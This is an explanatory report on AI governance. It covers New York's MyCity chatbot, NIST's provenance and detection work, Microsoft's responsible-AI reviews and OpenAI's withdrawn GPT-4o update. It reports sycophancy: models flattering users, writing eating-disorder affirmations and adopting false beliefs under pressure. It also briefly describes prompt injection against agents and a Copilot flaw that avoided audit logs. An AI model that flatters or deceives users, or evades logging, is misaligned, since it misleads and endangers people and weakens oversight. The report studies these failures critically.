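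By late 2025, more than two years after launch, OTI had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. The Comptroller's audit made seven recommendations, including structured red teaming, and OTI disagreed with all of them.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup reported that a member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February, 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". Mamdani's government has not given up on AI, and by July City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) was describing calls for him both to expand its use and to set limits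 on it.

### Provenance and detection

Provenance would not have solved MyCity's problem, which was unlawful advice. Users already knew that a chatbot was answering them, so a perfect watermark would only have confirmed the source. A watermark could have helped once the text left the site, for instance if a landlord had pasted an answer into an email to a tenant and presented it as the city's position.

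The profile's suggestions on provenance are general. One is to "Employ methods to trace the origin and modifications of digital content." Others are to write provenance requirements into suppliers' contracts, find out whether users understand labels, and measure false positives and false negatives in whatever method the organisation chooses. NIST compares the methods in its November 2024 report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4).

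In that report, NIST concludes that no single technique is a complete solution. It suggests provenance records may help the general public, while other kinds of detection may suit analysts, such as those at social media platforms. NIST also warns that transparency can create false trust, because authentic content can still mislead. A valid digital signature from the city government would have made MyCity's wrong answers look more reliable.

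NIST has also tested forensic detectors. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which generator teams built systems that wrote summaries meant to pass as human work, each based on a set of articles on a given topic. Detector teams built systems that scored how likely each summary was to be AI-generated. According to slides from a NIST workshop (NIST, 2025), six generator teams submitted 48 valid entries and 11 detector teams submitted 348.

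One of the main measures was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Some detectors could recognise the output of almost every generator, with an AUC close to 1 in the best pairings. But the output of some generators got past most detectors, and in the worst pairings the AUC was 0.5 or lower and the detector rated the AI summaries as almost certainly human. An average score for the whole field would therefore be of little use to a school or newspaper choosing a detector.

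One first-round detector gave scores at or near zero to both human-written summaries and summaries NIST had generated with GPT-3.5. Such a tool would almost never flag human writing as AI-generated, but it would be useless for detecting AI text.

Iyer and colleagues found that detectors improved over three rounds. The number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to eight to six, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out. The contest covered only summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, so its results don't apply to mixed texts. The models are now old, and NIST scheduled a new text challenge to launch in October 2026.

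### Whether a framework needs thresholds

None of the 212 actions limits how many wrong answers a chatbot may give. A city could discuss and document all of them and still launch a chatbot that gives unlawful advice. NIST acknowledges that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The framework does call for deployment to stop when a risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harms are actually occurring, but the deploying organisation decides whether its own case qualifies. The reporters had shown that MyCity's chatbot gave unlawful advice, but not that a business had followed it, so an official who wanted to keep the chatbot online could have argued that no severe harm had occurred.

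NIST says that acceptable risk depends on the use. One bad suggestion in 20 does no harm when a chatbot is proposing names for a new shop, but one unlawful answer in 20 is far too many when landlords are asking about housing law. Any single national limit would be too strict for the first use or too loose for the second.

This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but it doesn't excuse an organisation from setting its own. NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance wherever no established guideline exists. However, an organisation that skips this step faces no consequences, and NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

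The MyCity audit shows the difference a written limit makes. The city required simple pages to respond in under three seconds on average, and applications had to meet the speed standard before launch. OTI's own tests showed that the chatbot feature took more than 24 seconds to load, so the auditors could say that it had failed. OTI replied that this was a complex transaction with a limit of 30 seconds. That reply was weak, since the test involved only opening the feature, but the two sides were arguing about which written limit applied. The auditors cited no equivalent limit for accuracy. The two sides disagreed about how to measure it, and without a limit, even an agreed figure would not have settled whether the chatbot should stay online.

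A written limit alone would not have been enough, since the chatbot stayed online even when it was slow. Someone outside OTI would have needed the power to enforce the limit. A city council or state legislature could require agencies to set their own limits and publish them with test results before a launch. NIST has no such power, but its documents gave the Comptroller criteria for an audit.

As of late 2026, the framework and the profile are still voluntary. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) page, version 1.0 "is being updated", ahead of the formal review NIST promised by 2028. The profile dates from July 2024 and deliberately leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so its twelve risks reflect the much weaker models of that time.

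## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and its review of sensitive uses

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept and who may refuse a launch. Microsoft sets out its own decisions in the Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its product teams. The company wrote the first version in 2019 and published the second in June 2022. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in early September, describes a third version. The company rebuilt the standard over the previous year, partly to deal with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

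The 2022 text lists its requirements one by one, so it is the best guide to what a product team has to do. Smart Impression, one product that went through the procedure, drafts part of a radiologist's report. After the radiologist studies a scan and records the findings, a language model turns them into the "impression", the summary that other doctors use when they treat the patient.

### The impact assessment

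A team must fill in an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product. Microsoft requires the team to list the intended uses, the people who will use the output, the people it will affect and the failures the team can predict. For Smart Impression, the users are radiologists, the people affected are patients, and one predictable failure is a draft that leaves out a finding. Microsoft's guide to the assessment also has sections on how mature the technology is, how complex the task is and what role humans play. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever the team adds a use, and before each new stage of release.

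The Standard also requires teams to document acceptable error rates and "Responsible Release Criteria", the results a system should achieve before launch. New York City never set such limits for the accuracy of its chatbot. Teams must also document how long it would take to roll the system back or turn off a feature everywhere.

However, the team that wants to launch the product writes these limits itself, and missing one doesn't automatically stop the launch. If a system fails its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team has to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If the system fails its reliability criteria, the team has to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. A reviewer could insist on a delay in either case, but the standard does not require one.

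### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

The assessment also sorts uses into categories defined in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The Office of Responsible AI, the central team that manages the company's AI rules, decides which uses are restricted. The table's example of an unsupported use is illustrative.

| Category | Which uses it covers | What the team must do | Example |
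|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Uses on which the Office has placed specific limits | Follow the limits, which can amount to a ban | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
| Sensitive | Uses that could seriously affect people's opportunities, safety or rights | Report the case to the Office for review | Drafting radiology impressions |
| Unsupported | Foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or advises against | Warn customers in the documentation | Using Smart Impression on a type of scan nobody tested |

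A system counts as sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three triggers:

- It could have "a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". One example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could cause "significant physical or psychological injury", as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights". Cameras that analyse people in public spaces could do this by discouraging them from assembling.

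Health products often meet the first two triggers. Much ordinary text generation meets none, though Microsoft's 2025 submission to the G7 gives another example under human rights: synthetic media systems that could generate disinformation if they lacked guardrails.

The system depends on employees recognising a sensitive use, and Microsoft has not always described the triggers the same way. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated Microsoft training course, defines the first trigger more narrowly, as a use that might "directly result in the denial of consequential services". Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter affects their opportunities but may not directly deny anyone a job, so an employee who knew only the course's wording might not report it.

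### The report to the Office and the possible outcomes

According to the course, an employee reports a sensitive use through a central tool. A Responsible AI Champ, who promotes the rules in one part of the company, then gathers the facts with the Office and looks for an earlier decision on a similar case. If there is no earlier decision, or the case needs more expertise, the case goes to a working group of the Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft's senior leaders. Those leaders decide novel, high-impact cases. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a slightly different process, in which a specialist team within the Office handles the cases and consults a panel of experts in fields such as human rights and privacy.

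A review can end with approval under extra conditions, a change to the project's scope, or advice not to proceed. The course illustrates all three with a police agency that asked Microsoft for facial recognition. The agency wanted to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. The working group refused to support using it in traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. A false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and studies had found more errors for women and minorities. The agency then dropped that use. Microsoft agreed to build a trial version for the prisons on condition that people kept control of the system, staff received training and the agency consulted Microsoft again before using it for anything else.

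Reviews have also changed products that were already on sale. After one review, Microsoft restricted which customers could use Custom Neural Voice, a service that copies a person's voice. It has since barred customers from using the service to impersonate political figures in ways that could mislead the public. Microsoft (2022) also decided to examine every system said to infer people's emotions, noting that scientists do not agree on how to define emotions.

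Smart Impression was approved with conditions. The review identified "ungrounded content" as a main risk, meaning statements in the draft that the radiologist's findings do not support. The product team used software and practising radiologists to measure discrepancies such as invented findings and missing anatomical locations. It left the feature off by default, and a radiologist must sign off a draft before it can enter a patient's record.

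Microsoft then gave the feature to more than 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These figures show that the tool was useful but do not measure its accuracy. A busy radiologist might accept a draft with a mistake in it, or rewrite a correct one for style. The discrepancy measurements would be better evidence, but Microsoft's account does not include the results.

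### The pre-release review of generative AI

Teams must also put generative AI products through a separate review before release, whether or not the use is sensitive. They present their tests and safeguards to experts from across the company, who can add requirements. Employees first answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. At that rate most reviews probably have to be quick, and a wrong answer at the start could leave a risky product with too few requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

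Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, attacks the systems the company considers riskiest. It carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Product teams generally red-team the other systems themselves.

Much of the measurement is automatic. One language model plays a hostile user, the product responds, and another model judges whether the responses are harmful. People check a sample of the judgements against their own. This lets Microsoft test far more conversations than its staff could read. However, its own researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations that use one AI system to judge another, and have warned that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

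Microsoft's Phi-4 models, which developers can download, show the value and limits of this testing. When testers played speech to the version that accepts audio, it inferred sensitive attributes such as the speaker's personality or country of origin in 27 per cent of tests. A standing instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4 per cent, but a developer who runs the model on their own computer can leave the instruction out.

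### Monitoring after release

The 2022 Standard requires each team to plan which problems it will monitor, how often it will review them and when it will alert the Office. If customers start using a system in a new way, the team must either support that use and test it, or list it as unsupported. If evidence shows that a system does not work for one of its intended uses, the team can fix the problem, withdraw that use from its customer materials and warn customers, or discontinue the system.

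Outsiders find some of the problems. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. External researchers found one flaw that pre-release review had evidently missed. It let attackers use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

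Microsoft also reported that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products, rather than malfunctions or harmless use. This probably reflects what the company counts as an incident as much as how well the products work. Its response process grew out of computer security, which is designed to find attackers, so a misleading summary that a user believed would be much harder for it to detect.

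### The separate track for the most capable models

A sensitive-use review looks at what people will do with a system. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, looks at what a model is capable of, whatever product it ends up in. It began with three capabilities:

- giving significant help to someone developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- giving significant help with highly destructive cyberattacks
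- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research

Microsoft rates each model's risk in these areas as low, medium, high or critical. It may deploy models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards, while models rated high or critical receive further review and stronger protections. Microsoft has promised that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. In an early 2026 update, Microsoft explained how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, but said its operational policy had not changed.

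This is the clearest commitment to stop in any of Microsoft's published rules. But the company assigns the ratings and decides whether a risk has been reduced enough. Outside experts take part in the evaluations "as appropriate", and Microsoft has signed agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI, but has given neither a veto. The framework would also do little to protect a radiologist's patient, since a model can pose a low risk in all three areas and still leave a tumour out of a summary.

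### What the 2025 and 2026 reports disclose

The two annual reports contain more figures than most companies publish about their reviews.

| | 2024 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-use cases | 396 | More than 450 |
| Share involving generative AI | 77% | Not given |
| Share involving agents or similar autonomy | Not given | More than 30% |
| Share built for particular customers | Not given | Nearly 30% |
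| Generative AI cases before release | More than 1,300 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Uses refused | Not given | Not given |

The figures are hard to compare across years. Neither period covers the first half of 2025, and the categories changed, so it is unclear whether the share of generative AI rose. The 2026 report usually gives the 30 per cent figure for agents as a share of sensitive-use cases, but once gives it as a share of all generative AI releases. Microsoft warned in 2025 that a growing number of cases is not a sign of success.

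In the case studies, reviews led product teams to add safeguards. The team behind Copilot Voice, a spoken version of the assistant, blocked any output that differed too much from the voices on offer, so that the system could not imitate a real person. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own records, went through a sensitive-use review before its release to some American adults in May 2026. The reviewers worried that people might leave out important details. For example, someone might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long flight, which can cause a blood clot. The team therefore designed the system to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped to test it. Microsoft describes these tests but does not say how often the answers were wrong.

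Neither report names a product that a review stopped or gives the number of cases that ended in refusal, delay or a reduced scope. Both also omit how often reviewers disagreed with a product team and whether an executive ever overruled the reviewers. Microsoft lets employees raise concerns anonymously and updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover AI, but it does not report how many people used these channels or what happened when they did.

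A low refusal rate could be a sign that the rules work well, because employees may drop the worst ideas before submitting them. Customers may expect confidentiality, but Microsoft could publish totals without naming anyone. A count of conditions imposed and launches delayed would be even more informative than a count of refusals.

Outside checks cover only part of the procedure. Independent auditors have certified several Microsoft products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that the company has a suitable management process and applies it, but doesn't show whether a particular launch decision was right. In the past year Microsoft also hired ten outside firms for general risk testing and worked with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons. These organizations tested Microsoft's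 systems, but the reports contain no indication that they examined how Microsoft's reviewers reached their decisions.

### Agents and the move to continuing oversight

The rebuilt Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for AI applications that it deploys from other companies. The first chapter has core requirements for every model, platform or application, and further requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as when a system is an agent or holds long personal conversations. Microsoft can therefore update its rules for agents without rewriting the rest of the Standard.

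A single review before release is poorly suited to agents. When a chatbot writes a bad email, a person still decides whether to send it, but an agent may send it itself. An agent's abilities depend on which tools and files a customer connects to it, and its behaviour can change as it stores memories. An attacker may also hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Reviewers can't test every combination of these conditions in advance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) therefore argues for "a more continuous, lifecycle-based approach", with controls on agents' permissions and monitoring of their actions. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as part of a wider change in the industry as businesses move from chatbots to agents.

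Teams must now consider how an agent could misuse its tools, gain permissions it should not have, store false memories or interfere with other agents. Microsoft is also giving agents their own identities, so that an administrator can see which agent took an action and shut that agent down. The company still reviews products before release, and it handles more of these reviews than it used to.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through both kinds of oversight. It qualified for a sensitive-use review because it can take actions, although none of the three triggers mentions agents. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it refuses to assess individual employees' performance. It asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception is convenient, but it weakens the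 safeguard because a user who tells Cowork to answer all of the day's emails may never see a reply prompted by an attacker's message. Microsoft says that Cowork treats outside content with caution, flags suspected attacks and showed "a higher degree of resistance" in tests, but it gives no figure or basis for comparison.

Cowork also marks its output to show that AI helped produce it. The 2022 Standard required labels on images, audio and video meant for use elsewhere, but not on text. In July 2026 Microsoft signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, which does cover text.

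The team behind Ask Microsoft, a chatbot that answers customers' questions on Microsoft's websites, follows a firmer rule than the 2022 Standard. It tests whether the chatbot's answers match their sources and halts deployment if they fall below a set quality level. Microsoft doesn't say what the level is or whether a test has ever stopped a deployment.

### Whether responsible AI staff can stop a launch

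Microsoft had more than 540 people working on responsible AI by early 2025, over half of them full-time. Their influence depends on what happens when they disagree with a product team, which the company's reports don't show. Interviews with people who do this work at technology companies give some idea, but most published studies predate the rebuilt Standard and don't name the employers.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many described unclear accountability, incentives that worked against them, and managers who acted mainly in response to outside pressure. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar problems when they interviewed people responsible for AI ethics in technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. These interviewees struggled to get attention in workplaces organised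 around product launches and to express ethical harms in the metrics their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk.

Engineers outside these teams face similar limits. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. Job insecurity and company incentives often kept them from resolving their ethical concerns, and even those with some seniority had limited power to do so.

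These studies explain how a review can become ineffective, but not how often that happens. People who had a frustrating experience may be more willing to give an interview, and none of the studies counted how many launches reviewers had tried to stop. Microsoft's procedure addresses some of the complaints. A team has to report a sensitive use whether or not its manager is interested, and the Office is separate from the product teams. But Microsoft's senior leaders decide the hardest cases, and Kevin Scott, one of the two heads of its Responsible AI Council, is also its executive vice president of AI.

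*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023), an article in the newsletter Platformer, reported that the company had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. It had warned that Bing Image Creator could harm artists' livelihoods and had proposed safeguards such as blocking the names of living artists. Employees said that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting any of these safeguards.

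Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. It also said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's account and the team's could both be true, since Microsoft could have made changes other than the ones the team proposed. Without the review's records, outsiders can't tell whether those changes dealt with the risk or only made the launch easier to approve.

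## The GPT-4o update that passed OpenAI's release review and was withdrawn

OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, has published a fairly detailed account of an internal disagreement about a launch. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, although some of its testers had said the new version felt wrong. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch.

The problem with the update was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), added details from interviews with more than 40 current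 and former OpenAI employees. Some of these details are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

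*The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more worrying case from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, the change reached every user.

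The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI described that version's responses as "more balanced", but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version, had been "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

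The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only about four days, so it probably explains few of these cases. The cases are better evidence about the milder versions that people used for months.

### How training made the model more flattering

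ChatGPT's models first learn to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior.

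The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

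An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer about the cereal cafe scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even though the answers are the same and nobody has told the model to flatter.

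OpenAI didn't publish its real weights, so outsiders can't check this explanation. It is plausible, though, because people usually rate an answer before they have had time to act on it. The cafe's founder, for example, would rate the answer long before finding out that no customers came. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What each part of the review showed

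OpenAI's release review had several parts, which the company listed in roughly the order below.

| Step | What OpenAI looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
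| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentioned no failure |
| Red teaming | Known and new risks, for the most advanced models or risky new products | OpenAI did not say whether it did any |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update |

None of the offline tests in the review measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in the Model Spec. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the review. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and some experts told the Times they were astounded that OpenAI had none.

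OpenAI ran A/B tests on several candidates, giving each to some users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still had the old version. The candidate that became the April update was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The main warning came from the spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in these checks and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But according to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

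Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion was left out of the formal test results. That would still be a serious fault, because the decision-makers would have seen a vague complaint about style even though their colleagues had already identified the problem. The Times also places the team's check after the A/B test, so the testers may have been objecting to a version that had already done well in that test.

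The update had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision in its posts.

### Why the review could not stop a flattering model

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned people who wanted to misuse the model, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Sycophancy fell outside both groups. A person asking for an opinion on a business plan isn't trying to misuse anything, so OpenAI's review, like Microsoft's incident reporting, could miss harms that involve no misuse.

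OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then used an A/B test that included the same kind of ratings to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well on this test, so the test could show that people liked the update but was poor evidence that it was good for them.

That left the testers as the only part of the review likely to catch the problem, and they could only advise. Willison considered it OpenAI's biggest mistake to overrule them on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. The testers' position resembled that of the responsible AI staff in the interview studies.

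OpenAI could have delayed the update long enough to test the testers' complaint that the model praised people too much, by giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans. Stopping every launch that a tester dislikes would be impractical. People who have spent years shaping a chatbot's tone may object to any change, and OpenAI has not said how often earlier objections turned out to be wrong.

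### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release review
- give more weight to spot checks
- let volunteers try some models before release, in an "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
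- train models to flatter less, and let users choose between several personalities

The clearest progress came with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

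OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. The low test scores may therefore partly reflect the model having learned to avoid what the scoring system penalized. The results from real traffic are stronger evidence, although OpenAI called them preliminary and did the measuring itself.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped, and unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent.

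OpenAI has kept some of its other promises at least in part. Users can now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI also reported that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. This is similar to the promised alpha phase but not the same as letting ordinary users volunteer.

The record on blocking launches is less clear, and no personality problem is known to have stopped an OpenAI launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. However, OpenAI introduced these tests, along with other controls, on a model that was unusually good at hacking, not in response to flattery.

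A decision in August 2026 tested the promise more directly, when OpenAI was replacing ChatGPT's default models. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy, but it reports tests for related harms, in which simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model. In conversations about self-harm, 90.1 per cent of replies from one new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7 per cent for the model it replaced. The share of replies that violated the policies therefore tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent.

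OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Once again, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from live users than to a warning from another part of the review.

Unlike in 2025, OpenAI checked live conversations for bad responses as well as for popularity, and it published the unfavourable result. The new model also did better than the pre-June versions of GPT-5.5. But conversations about self-harm are probably a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a trial could easily miss a change in how the model handles them. Simulated conversations are a proxy measurement, and OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches based on "proxy measurements" even when A/B tests looked good, but it never said how bad a result had to be to block a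 launch.

### Sycophancy in later models

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy in three common ways. The first is to dispute a model's correct answer and count how often it switches to a wrong one. The second is to describe a user's background and opinions and count how often the model takes the user's side. The third is to test for social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image. A model that sticks to the facts may still praise a terrible poem, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of good results on the others.

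*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to a user who is sure of a false belief and keeps arguing for it, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A language model played the user and made a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. The tested model failed if it stated the false belief as a fact. A second set of conversations used stereotypes instead of factual errors.

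| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A short test would have missed many of these failures. The figures for false beliefs include a few cases (2 to 8 per cent, depending on the model) in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the results show how models behave under unusual pressure, not how often they mislead people.

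Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. In 50 to 89 per cent of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed in these models, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so better knowledge alone would not have prevented those failures.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a gentler test. They sent opening messages about 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message stated which way the user was leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, also found no steady improvement, with average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0.

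These findings are consistent with the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5. One company's progress would barely change an average across 17, and a model can stop overpraising users while still favouring arguments they want to hear.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether this bias affects people's decisions. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with having no chatbot. The participants seem to have learned something useful from the answers despite the slant. This is reassuring about everyday advice, but the tasks were mostly standard economic decisions, very different from the crises the Times described.

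### Whether commercial pressure was to blame

Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that it was risky to train chatbots to keep people coming back. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Hill and Valentino-DeVries link the April decision to OpenAI's need to justify its $500 billion valuation. By then, OpenAI had come to treat the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success.

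Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She said it pays attention to whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because it praises them. OpenAI had to withdraw the April update even though it did well on this measure.

When OpenAI launched the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, and some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. In October, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman announced a coming version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for users who wanted it. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't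 connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

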